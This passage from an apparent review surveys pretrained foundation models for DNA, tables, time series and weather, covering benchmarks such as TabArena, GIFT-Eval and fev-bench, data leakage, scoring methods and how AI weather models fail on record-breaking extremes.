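DNA has only four letters, A, C, G and T, and far more DNA sequence is available than protein sequence. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, NVIDIA and several universities, is the largest test of whether raw sequence is enough. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) reports that the model was trained on 9 trillion letters of DNA, from bacteria to humans. Evo 2 predicts the next letter from those before it, as GPT-3 does with words, and can take in a million letters at once. To score a mutation, a researcher runs the original and altered sequences through the model and compares their probabilities, much as with proteins.

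The model's code page, *Evo 2*, offers a version with 20 billion weights that matches the 40-billion version and runs twice as fast. This helps users but is a poor sign for further scaling, though the developers may have changed more than the size. arogozhnikov places Evo 2 near the bottom of the ProteinGym leaderboard, although DNA models might be expected to do well there because genes encode proteins.

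Mutations outside the genes pose a harder problem. Most human DNA does not code for protein, but some of it controls when and where genes are active, so a mutation there can change how much of a protein a cell makes without changing the protein itself. AlphaGenome, a specialist model from Google DeepMind, was trained on laboratory measurements to predict such effects. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model takes in a million letters of DNA and predicts what experiments would record along them, such as which stretches are open for proteins to bind and how active each gene is. Comparing its predictions for the original and altered sequences gives the predicted effect of a mutation. Nature Asia's Japanese summary, *ゲノミクス:AlphaGenomeはDNA変異の影響を予測する*, puts the number of such signals at 5,930 for humans and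 1,128 for mice, and reports that AlphaGenome matched or beat the best existing models on 25 of 26 tests of mutation effects, which DeepMind's own team ran.

AlphaGenome is specialised for gene regulation, but it comes close to the setting that Tripuraneni and colleagues analysed, in which thousands of labelled tasks share one encoder. It is also trained on the kinds of tasks its users care about. Evo 2 is trained only to predict the next nucleotide, and much regulatory DNA provides little information for that task. Patel and Kundaje (2026), in *Short-Context Regulatory DNA Language Models with Motif-Discovery Regularization*, explain that regulatory signals are short, scattered, loosely arranged and poorly conserved by evolution. A model that learns from evolutionary conservation will therefore have difficulty detecting them.

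Independent tests support this explanation, although developers' own reports are often more favourable. *The DNA dialect*, a guide to these models, reports that tasks, settings and even results often differ between developers' studies. Patel, Singhal and colleagues (2025) therefore built a common set of tests for regulatory DNA in *DART-Eval*. They used label-free models zero-shot, with a small added predictor and with fine-tuning, and compared them with models trained from scratch on the task. The label-free models performed inconsistently. *Probing 3D Chromatin Structure Awareness in Evo2 DNA Language Model* (2026) tested Evo 2 on how DNA folds inside the cell nucleus, which brings distant control regions into contact with genes. It found limits and attributes them to the model's architecture. No independent benchmark appears to have compared Evo 2 directly with AlphaGenome, so the size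 of the gap between them on regulatory mutations is unknown.

Label-free training on DNA can work better when developers add data from other species or select the training sequences. *A comprehensive survey of genome language models in bioinformatics* singles out GPN-MSA, which uses alignments of genomes from different species. Its developers have published scores for about nine billion possible single-letter changes to the human genome, roughly three for every position. The scores were among the best available for flagging harmful changes, both inside and outside genes. Patel and Kundaje instead trained ARSENAL on short stretches rich in regulatory DNA. It beat other DNA language models at predicting the effects of regulatory mutations without labels. When they added its embeddings to a supervised predictor of open DNA, the combination also beat strong models trained from scratch in several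 cell types.

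## Shared leaderboards: tables and time series

Pretrained models for forecasting and for analysing tables compete on public leaderboards with methods that statisticians have refined for decades. The organisers choose the datasets and the score, and anyone can submit a method, so a leaderboard compares dozens of models, more than one research group could easily test. However, the answers are public, unlike those in a blind competition, so a model may have trained on them. Ranks also average results over very different datasets, but most users have only one, and the top-ranked model may not be the best for it.

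Tables and time series are also a demanding test of broad reuse because, unlike protein data, they can be about many different subjects.

### How TabPFN learns from invented tables

A typical table has a row for each case, such as a patient, and a column for each attribute, one of which the user wants to predict. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, point out that a word means much the same in every document, but the meaning of a value varies between tables. The number 37 might be a temperature in one table and an age in another. For about 20 years, the strongest methods have therefore been trained from scratch on each table, above all gradient-boosted decision trees, which fit many small trees of yes-or-no questions, each correcting the errors of the trees before it.

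TabPFN, a model by Hollmann and colleagues at the University of Freiburg and the company Prior Labs, carries over a way of learning from tables instead of facts about their contents. The researchers wrote a program that invents tables. For each table, it randomly chooses general settings, such as the number of rows and columns, and then a network of causes and effects, in which A and B might influence C, which influences D. Each link is a randomly chosen function, such as a small neural network or a set of rules, with some noise added. To make a row, the program feeds random numbers into the start of the network and passes them through it. It then picks some points in the network as columns and another as the target. It also imitates the flaws of real tables, such as missing values.

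The program generated about 100 million tables. The researchers hid the target in some rows of each table and trained a Transformer to predict it from the other rows. Pretraining took two weeks on eight consumer graphics cards, a tiny fraction of the computing used to train the cell model TranscriptFormer on 1,000 H100 chips.

TabPFN does in-context learning with an entire dataset as the prompt. A hospital, for example, could give it one table containing past patients with known outcomes and new patients whose outcomes are unknown. The network compares each cell with the others in its row, then with the same column in other rows, and returns a probability for each new patient after a single pass.

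The program that invents the tables acts as what statisticians call a prior, a statement of which processes are plausible before anyone has seen the data. The ideal prediction under a prior is

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) · p(φ | D) dφ

Here D is the set of labelled rows, x is a new row, y is its unknown label, and φ (phi) is a process that might have produced the table. The formula averages the predictions of all possible processes, giving more weight to those that fit the labelled rows.

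Suppose the prior contains only two processes, equally likely at first. One makes 80% of patients ill and the other 20%. The hospital has three labelled patients, two ill and one well. The first process produces that sequence with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 and the other with probability 0.032, so their weights become 0.8 and 0.2. The predicted chance that the next patient is ill is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Nobody can do this calculation exactly for a realistic prior, but training a network to minimise its average error over tables drawn from the prior pushes it towards the same answer, which is how TabPFN approximates it.

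According to *Seldon TFM family* (2026), which introduces a rival model, the method works well to the extent that a real table resembles those drawn from the prior. If the true rate of illness in the example is 60%, the formula settles on the 80% process as rows accumulate, because that is the closer of the two. After 100 patients, 60 of them ill, the odds for 80% are about a trillion to one, and they grow with more data. TabPFN's real prior is far richer, but gaps in it still matter. *FTFM* (2026), which presents another rival, links its model's lower rankings on some kinds of table to a prior that contained no columns with many categories, no grouped rows and no change over time.

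### Against tuned trees

Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 real datasets with at most 10,000 rows and 500 columns. They ran ten tests on each dataset, each time holding out a tenth of the rows, and tuned the other methods for up to four hours. They scored the 29 classification datasets by ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one. TabPFN took 2.8 seconds on average and scored 0.939. Tuned CatBoost, a leading version of boosted trees, scored 0.822, and AutoGluon, which combines many tuned models, scored 0.914.

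These are normalised scores, in which the best method on each dataset gets 1 and the worst gets 0. If the raw scores on a dataset ranged only from 0.90 to 0.92, the normalised gap of 0.117 between TabPFN and tuned CatBoost would amount to about 0.002. The result is better evidence of how consistently TabPFN won than of how much a hospital would gain, and CatBoost still won on some datasets. A more practical finding is that TabPFN matched default CatBoost with half the training rows, which is the kind of saving in labels the Stanford report promised.

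The researchers expected tree-based models or AutoGluon to do better than TabPFN on larger tables and on numerical targets that jump abruptly. TabPFN was also slow to make predictions. With 10,000 training rows and 10 columns, it took 0.2 seconds to score one new row, compared with 0.0002 seconds for CatBoost, a difference that matters to a bank checking card payments.

### TabArena and what lies beyond it

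When developers compare their own model with rivals, readers may suspect that the rivals were poorly tuned. TabArena addresses this by testing all models with a common procedure that its maintainers keep updating. Erickson and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, chose 51 datasets from 1,053 candidates and ran 16 models about 25 million times. They found that pretrained models for small data, and some newer neural networks trained from scratch, matched or beat boosted trees. *Position* (2026), a paper on claims to the state of the art, notes that a model performs best on TabArena only when researchers combine several tuned versions of it. A leaderboard that ran every method with default settings would therefore have favoured the pretrained models, which need the least tuning.

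TabArena ranks methods by Elo, a rating borrowed from chess. The difference between two ratings gives the expected chance of winning:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400))

Tree-based models no longer lead on ordinary tables of modest size. According to *TabPFN-3.5* (Prior Labs, 2026), the TabPFN-3.5 model family, released in September 2026, ranked first among 89 methods. It led Google's TabFM by 84 points, which means winning about 62% of the time. Its strongest version won 57% of the test splits against the best pretrained rival and 96% against the best method that was not pretrained. Every method in the top ten was either a pretrained model or a heavily optimised system that automates the choice of models.

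Only two of TabArena's 51 datasets exceed 100,000 rows, by the count in *TabAbax* (2026). TabArena also splits rows at random, which can be the wrong test. *Beyond IID* (Purucker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of fraud detection. An investigator looking for fraud among past transactions can fairly test a model on a random sample from the same period, but a bank that wants to stop new fraud has to test it on transactions later than any in the training data. Similarly, a model meant for a new hospital should be tested on a hospital absent from its training data. The researchers call this a grouped split. In the terms used earlier, a random split measures generalisation, while splits by time or group measure transfer.

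The BeyondArena benchmark has 142 datasets covering all three kinds of split, with up to a million training rows. It compares traditional methods, each tried with 25 random settings, with three pretrained models run without tuning. The pretrained models were clearly best on half the datasets and level with the best traditional method on another fifth. They were clearly worse on 42, most often where tables were large or the split was grouped.

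Pretrained models also seemed weak on datasets split by date, but much of that came from dataset size, since 57% of those datasets had more than 100,000 rows, compared with 8% of the rest. When Purucker and colleagues considered all the characteristics together, only size and grouping made a significant difference. Part of the penalty for size came from the scoring, because two of the three models could not run on the largest tables and received the score of a default random forest, a simple set of decision trees. Scoring does not explain the whole penalty, though, because TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2 did run on those tables and still fell far behind.

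The gap has narrowed since. The first TabPFN could handle up to 1,000 rows, and the version in *Nature* 10,000. TabPFN-3.5 accepts a million rows and 6,000 columns, and Prior Labs places it first overall on BeyondArena. Tuned neural networks trained from scratch still lead on large, grouped and dated tables, but TabPFN-3.5 matches the best of them on grouped and dated splits among tables of up to 100,000 rows.

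Prior Labs reached first place on BeyondArena partly by tuning its synthetic tables towards wide tables, grouped tables and columns with many categories, where the benchmark had found pretrained models weak. In some datasets, it also let its model see which group each row belonged to, information the benchmark's standard procedure does not provide. The company also reports first place on five other benchmarks, so the gains are probably real, but a model that improves on the datasets that exposed its faults still needs testing on new ones.

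The people who run these boards also have a stake in the results. Some of TabArena's maintainers helped to build TabPFN or its rival TabICL, and several of BeyondArena's creators work with Prior Labs. They declared this, published their code and data, and reported results that were unflattering to their own models, which makes deliberate bias unlikely. Evaluations by outside teams are still useful, such as *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026), whose title states its conclusion.

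### Turning a series into model inputs

A time series is a run of measurements at regular intervals, such as a shop's daily sales. Forecasters traditionally fit a small model to each series. Two standard models are ARIMA, which predicts from recent values and recent forecast errors, and exponential smoothing, which gives recent values the most weight. A pretrained forecaster predicts the next values from the series' history without being fitted to that series.

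Amazon's Chronos is the closest to language modelling. It rescales the series, sorts each value into one of a fixed set of bins, and treats each bin as a word. It learns to predict the next word, and produces a range of possible futures by sampling many continuations. Google's TimesFM cuts the series into patches of 32 steps and turns each patch into one token, so a history of 512 days becomes 16 tokens. It predicts numbers directly, including quantiles, such as the value the outcome should fall below 90% of the time. Salesforce's Moirai also reads patches, but its first version predicted a mixture of standard probability distributions. Patches and quantiles have since become the usual choice, and Amazon adopted them for Chronos-2.

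Artificial data now play a large part in time-series forecasting too. Petralia, Gavaudan and colleagues (2026), in *Timestral*, a report from the French company Mistral, describe forecasting models as close relatives of TabPFN, with the training mixture as the prior. Artificial series made up 10% of the training series for the first Chronos and 20% for the first TimesFM. Mistral's Timestral models are pretrained only on artificial series and train on real ones only in a shorter final stage. In the original Chronos-2 paper, Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2025) report that a version trained only on artificial series did slightly worse than one trained on a mixture of real and artificial series. TabPFN-3.5, with no extra training on time series, beat an earlier TabPFN that Prior Labs had adapted to forecasting.

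### Scoring a forecast

Forecast errors in tonnes and in euros cannot be averaged, so benchmarks divide each error by that of a simple rule. The usual rule is the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same point in the last cycle. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, give the standard formula for the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE:

MASE = (average error of the forecast) ÷ (average change from one cycle to the next in the history)

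Suppose a shop sold 100, 140, 180 and 120 units in the four quarters of one year and 110, 150, 200 and 130 in the next. Quarterly sales rose by 10, 10, 20 and 10 units, an average of 12.5. In the third year the shop actually sold 120, 155, 215 and 140.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Average error | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual sales | 120 | 155 | 215 | 140 | | |
| Seasonal naive forecast | 110 | 150 | 200 | 130 | 10 | 0.80 |
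| Model's forecast | 112 | 160 | 205 | 133 | 7.5 | 0.60 |

The model's relative error is 0.60 ÷ 0.80 = 0.75, which means that it made 25% less error than repeating last year.

GIFT-Eval, which Aksu, Woo and colleagues introduced in *GIFT-Eval* (2024), averages such ratios over 97 combinations of dataset, frequency and forecast length. It uses the geometric mean, in which halving the error on one task cancels out doubling it on another. The creators of fev-bench, Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, put together 100 tasks from seven domains. It reports a skill score, the percentage by which a model's error falls below the seasonal naive forecast's, which would be 25% for the shop. Petralia and colleagues collected these scores in mid-October 2026:

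| Model | Developer | GIFT-Eval relative MASE (lower is better) | fev-bench skill score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestral-209M | Mistral | 0.658 | 39.5% |
| t0-gamma | The Forecasting Company | 0.661 | 38.0% |
| TimesFM-3 | Google | 0.667 | 37.8% |
| Toto-2.0-2.5B | Datadog | 0.696 | 32.5% |
| Chronos-2 | Amazon | 0.698 | 35.5% |
| Moirai-2.0 | Salesforce | 0.728 | 27.2% |

Model size explains little of this ranking. A Timestral model with 28 million weights beat the Toto model with 2.5 billion on both benchmarks. Within the Toto family, going from 313 million weights to 2.5 billion cut the GIFT-Eval error by only about 1%. Small models also need little computing power. *Chronos-2* (2026), a later guide to Amazon's model, reports that the model, which has 120 million weights, runs on a low-end laptop.

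### What first place is worth

The top three models on GIFT-Eval score within 0.01 of one another, and how developers enter a model can change its score by more than that. TiRex-2 appears twice on GIFT-Eval, scoring 0.678 as a "pretrained" entry and 0.697 as a "zero-shot" one, and its developers used a separate version for fev-bench. Claims to lead often apply only to a filtered set of models. IBM Research described one of its models as top for point forecasts among zero-shot, replicable models without data leakage, and another as top for probabilistic forecasts among replicable, non-agentic models.

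The method of averaging can also change which model looks better. When Google released TimesFM-3 in August 2026, Jain and Sen's *TimesFM-3* compared models by average rank. Suppose model A makes 1% less error than model B on two tasks and 50% more on a third. A has the better average rank, 1.33 to 1.67, but its geometric mean error is 14% higher. Average rank is the better guide for someone who cares how often a model wins, and the geometric mean for someone who cares how large its errors are. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) instead sorts series by eight structural features. TimesFM-3 came first on at least five of the eight in every set of tasks, so it was strong overall but still lost on some kinds of series.

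The seasonal naive forecast is also easy to beat. Ebrahim and colleagues tested TimesFM-3 on 1,000 monthly series from M4, a 2018 forecasting competition. TimesFM-3 reduced error by 29% relative to the seasonal naive forecast, but an automatic ARIMA, fitted to each series separately, reduced it by 28%. Someone who saw only the first figure might credit pretraining with a gain that a decades-old method nearly matches. On the competition's score, four of the original entries beat every pretrained model in the test, and TimesFM-3 did about as well as the entries that finished fifth to seventh.

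Pretraining helped more when the history was short, as the theory of the label curve predicts. With only the last 24 months of data, TimesFM-3 had a MASE of 1.05 and automatic ARIMA had 1.18. With the full history, typically more than 20 years, they scored 0.93 and 0.94.

MASE can be a poor measure of forecasts for series that are mostly zeros. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, scored Chronos models on daily rainfall from American gauges, where about 73% of days are dry. The median forecast was zero on most days, so a model with 20 million weights and larger ones had identical MASE on at least 97% of test windows. Ebrahim and colleagues found a similar problem with products that sell only occasionally. A forecast of zero sales every day had a lower MASE than TimesFM-3, but a shop that followed either would keep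 running out of stock. When they used the average of TimesFM-3's quantiles instead of the median, the forecast became useful, though no better than the average of past sales.

### Extra variables

Most forecasters know more than the history of one series. In Jain and Sen's example, an ice cream retailer also knows next month's promotions, the weather forecast and how many cones were sold. Such variables are called covariates. Earlier pretrained models mostly ignored them. Shchur and colleagues included covariates in 46 of fev-bench's 100 tasks and found that ignoring them made the models less accurate.

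Newer models read the extra series alongside the main one. In the ice cream example, TimesFM-3 learns from past data how much a promotion raises sales, then adds about 20% to its forecast for each future promotion day. Google ran the same model with and without the extra series on all three of its benchmarks, and it ranked better with them. Since only the inputs differed, this is good evidence that the extra series help. Ansari and colleagues likewise found that Chronos-2's largest lead over earlier models was on tasks with covariates, which it had learned to use entirely from artificial data.

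A model may still fail to use the information it receives. ARIMA users normally specify that monthly data repeat every 12 months, but TimesFM-3 gets only the raw numbers. When Ebrahim and colleagues added the month of the year as a covariate in eight tests on seasonal series, the model's error rose in seven.

### Language models as forecasters

Developers also tried to forecast time series with models trained on text. They converted a series into vectors, passed them through GPT-2 or Meta's LLaMA, and trained a final layer to turn the output into a forecast. They hoped that what the models had learned from sequences of words would carry over to sequences of numbers, which would have been a striking case of broad reuse.

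Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, tested this by ablation, removing part of a system to see whether it matters. They took three popular forecasters of this kind, OneFitsAll, Time-LLM and CALF, and made three altered copies of each. One copy had no language model, one had a single untrained attention layer in its place, and one had a single untrained Transformer block. They left the rest of each system unchanged and trained every version on the task. They used 13 datasets, from electricity use to COVID-19 deaths, and two measures of error, which gave 26 comparisons for each forecaster. An altered copy did best in all 26 for Time-LLM, 22 for CALF and 19 for OneFitsAll.

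Those counts slightly favor the copies, because three copies competed against each original. If the language model made no difference, the original would win about a quarter of the time by chance, or six or seven of the 26. OneFitsAll won seven, CALF four and Time-LLM none, so the language models did not help these systems and may have hurt them.

Further tests also showed no benefit from the language models. Replacing their pretrained weights with random ones did not affect accuracy. Shuffling the order of the input values made no appreciable difference, although it should have hurt a system that understood sequences. The language models did not help even with only 10% of the training data, where pretraining should help most. Removing them made training and prediction up to a thousand times faster.

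*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, calls the wider evidence mixed and warns that an ablation that also changes the input processing or tuning budget tests a different system. Tan and colleagues largely avoided this problem by keeping the other parts the same. Their result applies to text models inside numerical forecasters, not to Chronos or TimesFM, which were trained on time series, or to a chatbot that reads the news before making a prediction.

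### Test data the model has already seen

Benchmarks and pretraining collections both draw on public archives, so they can overlap. Yang and colleagues distinguish direct leakage, where a model trained on the test series itself, from indirect leakage, where it trained on closely related data, such as a nearby weather station's record of the same days. Ebrahim and colleagues cite a finding by Meyer and others that only about 6% of the 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 pretrained forecasters had never appeared in any model's training data.

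*Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer et al., 2025) describes a benchmark whose creators had unknowingly included three datasets used to pretrain TimesFM and two other models. On those datasets, the models pretrained on them led by 47% to 184% in squared error. The larger figure must be relative to the winner's error, since no error can fall by more than 100%. On the other datasets, the best pretrained model led by only 0.3% to 14%. The datasets differ, so leakage may not explain the whole gap. GIFT-Eval's creators tested for leakage more directly by retraining Moirai without their benchmark's training data. Yang and colleagues report that the original Moirai had done better on most of the affected datasets, and that its advantage grew with the length of the forecast. GIFT-Eval now comes with a separate pretraining collection that its creators checked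 for overlap.

Yang and colleagues' own study found a much smaller effect. Chronos's training data include some American rain gauges but not others in the same network, which are a median of 39 kilometres from the nearest included gauge. The researchers matched 299 test windows, value by value, to Chronos's released training files and compared them with 300 windows from the excluded gauges over the same years. Chronos did slightly worse on the gauges it had trained on, apparently because their rainfall was harder to predict. After they adjusted for difficulty, any advantage from training on a gauge was at most about 5% of the model's training loss. The limit rose to just under 6% when they allowed for neighbouring gauges recording the same storms.

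They then added copies of test windows to the training data of several models and continued training. Most models needed between 8 and 80 exposures to a copied window before they forecast it measurably better, and Moirai showed no improvement after 320. The researchers estimated that each day of the rain records came up only about once in Chronos's normal training. A series that appears once in a very large collection may therefore have little effect on a model's score, but one that appears repeatedly could inflate it. The study covers only rainfall and one family of released models, so it cannot rule out inflated scores on the leaderboards in general.

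### Series unlike the training data

The surest way to rule out leakage is to test on series that did not exist during training. Ebrahim and colleagues wrote down their hypotheses and procedure in advance, then generated 7,200 series from nine known processes, including seasonal patterns, sudden jumps and growth that levels off. Each method received between 24 and 200 observations and forecast the next 12. TimesFM-3's training data may still have included similar series, because Google trained it partly on artificial ones.

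TimesFM-3 had the lowest error in 16 of the 36 combinations of process and length, and classical methods had the lowest in the other 20. TimesFM-3 was more reliable, with an error at most 1.31 times that of the best method in any combination, whereas every classical method had at least 2.2 times the best method's error in at least one. Automatic ARIMA did worst with only two years of monthly data, too little for it to fit a seasonal pattern. With four years or more, it was 21% to 24% more accurate than TimesFM-3 on data from a seasonal ARIMA process.

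The other pretrained models were less dependable. Chronos-2 and the previous version of TimesFM usually came close to the best method, but in the worst case their errors were 2.75 and 2.18 times as large as the best method's, so a good leaderboard average is a poor guide to how badly a model can fail.

TimesFM-3 was less reliable over longer forecasts. One test series followed an S-shaped growth curve and levelled off near 200. Over a 48-step forecast, all three pretrained models in that test predicted a decline, and TimesFM-3's forecast fell to 128 on average. Its MASE was 8.37, compared with 2.51 for automatic ARIMA and 1.11 for the naive forecast.

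The results were less unfavorable to TimesFM-3 on real data from after its training period. The researchers used each method to forecast 101 American economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, well after TimesFM-3's documented real-world training data ends in November 2023. Automatic ARIMA had a mean MASE of 0.54 and TimesFM-3 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. A few large misses raised TimesFM-3's average. For example, short-term interest rates had fallen in 2024, and the model forecast that they would fall much further than they did.

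## Tests outside the training conditions: weather, atoms and orbits

Ebrahim and colleagues kept leaked data out of their test by inventing new series. In the physical sciences, researchers can go further by withholding a whole regime (a range of conditions, such as the strongest storms or the most distorted crystals) from training and scoring the model on that regime alone. A random split cannot test how a model handles an unseen regime, because it would put severe storms in both the training and the test data. Weather, atoms and orbits suit such tests because a measured quantity, such as air pressure or the force on an atom, can mark where a regime begins, and researchers can often get the right answer from physics.

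### Aurora: one weather model, four kinds of forecast

Weather services traditionally forecast by estimating the present state of the atmosphere, then solving equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture on a global grid. Developers of AI weather models usually compare their models with the systems of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The centre runs one very detailed forecast, HRES, and an ensemble of 50 forecasts that start from slightly different states to show how uncertain the outlook is. Most AI weather models learn from the centre's ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines old observations with a physical model.

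Microsoft's Aurora is the clearest attempt at a foundation model in this field. *A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) describes a network with 1.3 billion weights that uses two successive states of the atmosphere to predict the state six hours later. The network feeds each prediction back in as input, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. An encoder converts data with different variables, altitudes and grid sizes into one standard three-dimensional representation, a Transformer moves that representation forward in time, and a decoder turns it back into maps.

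Pretraining Aurora took about two and a half weeks on 32 graphics processors and used more than a million hours of data. The total exceeds a century because it includes several records of the same years as well as simulated climates. *MAUSAM* (2025), an assessment of AI forecasts for the South Asian monsoon, lists ERA5, ECMWF and American forecasts, and the CMIP6 climate simulations among Aurora's training data. Bodnar and colleagues report that adding more kinds of data improved the model, especially on extreme values, and that each tenfold increase in model size improved its validation score by about 6%.

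They then fine-tuned Aurora for four tasks and compared it with the systems forecasters use. In these comparisons, a "target" is one combination of variable, forecast length and, where it applies, altitude.

| Task | Fine-tuning data | Operational rival | Share of targets on which Aurora matched or beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air pollution, 5 days ahead | 2017–2022, plus lower-quality records from 2003 | Europe's CAMS service | 74% |
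| Ocean waves, 10 days ahead | 2016–2021 | ECMWF's wave model | 86% |
| Tropical cyclone tracks, 5 days ahead | ECMWF analyses | Official forecasts from seven centres | 100% |
| Weather on a fine 0.1° grid, 10 days ahead | 2016–2022 | HRES | 92% |

Air pollution is the best of these tests of reuse because Aurora was pretrained mainly on weather. CAMS simulates the chemistry with hundreds of equations, so it takes about ten times as much computing to run as ECMWF's weather model. *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of an AI Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Atmospheric Chemistry* (2026) describes two stages of adaptation. The developers first continued training the pretrained weights on short forecasts. For longer forecasts they used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the weights and trains a small add-on to them. On every target, the adapted model did better than the same network trained from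 scratch, by 54% on average. On fine-grid weather, where data go back only to 2016, the average gain from pretraining was 25%. Transfer theory predicts gains like these when a task has a short record of its own and shares much of its structure with the pretraining data.

Each adaptation took a small team four to eight weeks, and Aurora's pollution forecasts run about 50,000 times as fast as those of CAMS. But Aurora was trained on the output of the systems it beats, takes its starting state from them, and in the pollution and wave tests was scored against their estimates of what happened. CAMS was still better at the 12-hour forecast for the lower atmosphere and at predicting ozone very high up.

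These tests used later dates than the training data rather than a random split, but most of the weather in them was similar to the weather in training. In the North Atlantic and Eastern Pacific, Aurora's errors in predicting cyclone tracks were 6% smaller than the official forecast's one day ahead and 20% to 25% smaller two to five days ahead. A cyclone's track depends largely on the winds that carry it, which are common. Its strength is harder to predict because violent storms are rare.

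### Removing the strongest storms from training

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed strong storms from the training data of an AI weather model to test whether it could predict storms stronger than any it was trained on. The model, FourCastNet, learns from ERA5. They measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at sea level, which falls as the storm intensifies. One version of the model trained on all the data from 1979 to 2015. Another trained only on moments when sea-level pressure was at least 988 hectopascals throughout the tropics, which excluded storms of roughly Category 3 to 5 and removed a quarter of the data. As a control, a third version trained on data with a random quarter removed but every strong storm kept. The researchers trained each version five times from different random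 starting weights.

The test used the 20 Category 5 storms of 2018 to 2023, whose pressure fell below 970 hPa. The full model and the control both predicted the intensification fairly well, though they made the storms somewhat too weak. The version trained without strong tropical storms failed. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds rose by 85 miles an hour in a day, all its forecasts began by weakening the storm, and pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. When Sun and colleagues started the forecasts from a storm that was already severe, the model weakened it towards the range in its training data. An emergency planner would have received a forecast of a moderate hurricane, with no sign of error.

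The three versions were about equally accurate on ordinary global weather, on weaker cyclones and on the tracks of strong ones. So neither a test on typical days nor an average score would have revealed the failed model's fault.

Sun and colleagues also trained versions of the model with strong storms removed from the training data for only one ocean basin. The version trained without strong North Atlantic storms could still forecast Category 5 hurricanes there to some extent, because it had learned from typhoons in the Western Pacific. The reverse also worked, and for 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms the forecasts were about as good as the full model's. Low-pressure systems outside the tropics did not help, although their pressures were just as low. They draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from heat released by condensing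 water, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two. The model could apply what it had learned about tropical cyclones in one ocean to another, but it could not predict a cyclone stronger than any it had been trained on.

Even the full model did not obey the physics exactly. Near the centre of a real cyclone, the wind speed balances the pressure gradient, but in FourCastNet's forecasts this balance broke down within about 200 kilometres of the centre. Sun and colleagues expect their findings to extend to other AI weather models, but they tested only one model and one kind of extreme event. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Huawei's Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks from 2020 to 2024 better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on the few storms that turned abruptly.

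### Record-breaking weather and the right comparison

Retraining a weather model takes a lot of computing, so Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested already trained models on record-breaking weather from 2020. They counted a record whenever the temperature or wind at a point on the map went beyond anything recorded there in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017, the models' training period. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, many of them at neighbouring points in the same event.

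Over all weather conditions, the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi generally had smaller errors than HRES, except for Pangu-Weather on temperature. For record-breaking events, HRES was more accurate than all three at almost every forecast length. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated their intensity. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken, as if there were a soft limit on how extreme the forecasts for each place could be. Results for 2018 were the same. Zhang and colleagues inferred that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

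Wessel and colleagues argued in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) that the comparison was unfair to the AI models. Models like GraphCast are trained to minimize squared error, which rewards predicting the average of the possible outcomes, as it did with the cell models. HRES instead predicts one physically possible outcome. Suppose that on a certain kind of day HRES predicts 40°C, and the temperature reaches 40 half the time and 36 the other half. A well-trained AI model predicts 38 each time. Over all these days, the AI model's mean squared error is 4 and HRES's is 8, so the AI model is the better forecaster. But if the local record is 39 and the researcher examines only the days that broke it, HRES is exactly right and the AI model is always 2 degrees too cool.

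Zhang and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They repeated the test on cases where the forecast, rather than the observation, exceeded the record, and they varied the threshold at which a forecast counted as predicting a record. HRES still performed better. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) reports the opposite for the same three AI models and HRES. Its method converts each model's single-number forecasts into probabilities before scoring them, which removes the penalty for predicting an average. With this method, GraphCast and Fuxi were the most informative on most extremes, including record levels. Some of the disagreement may come from the data treated as the truth, since Zhang and colleagues mainly scored the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's own analyses.

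Comparing models that issue probabilities is the better way to settle the matter. Wessel and colleagues compared two such systems from Google, WeatherNext Gen (based on GenCast) and WeatherNext 2 (based on FGN), with ECMWF's ensemble on predictions of heat over land in 2022. They used the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a record a 30% chance scores 0.49 if the record is broken and 0.09 if it isn't. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's score for record heat was 24% better than the ensemble's, and WeatherNext Gen's was 21% better. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than all 50 of ECMWF's forecasts, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. During the heatwave of July 2022, the temperature in London was higher than all of ECMWF's ensemble forecasts, even those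 issued 12 hours earlier.

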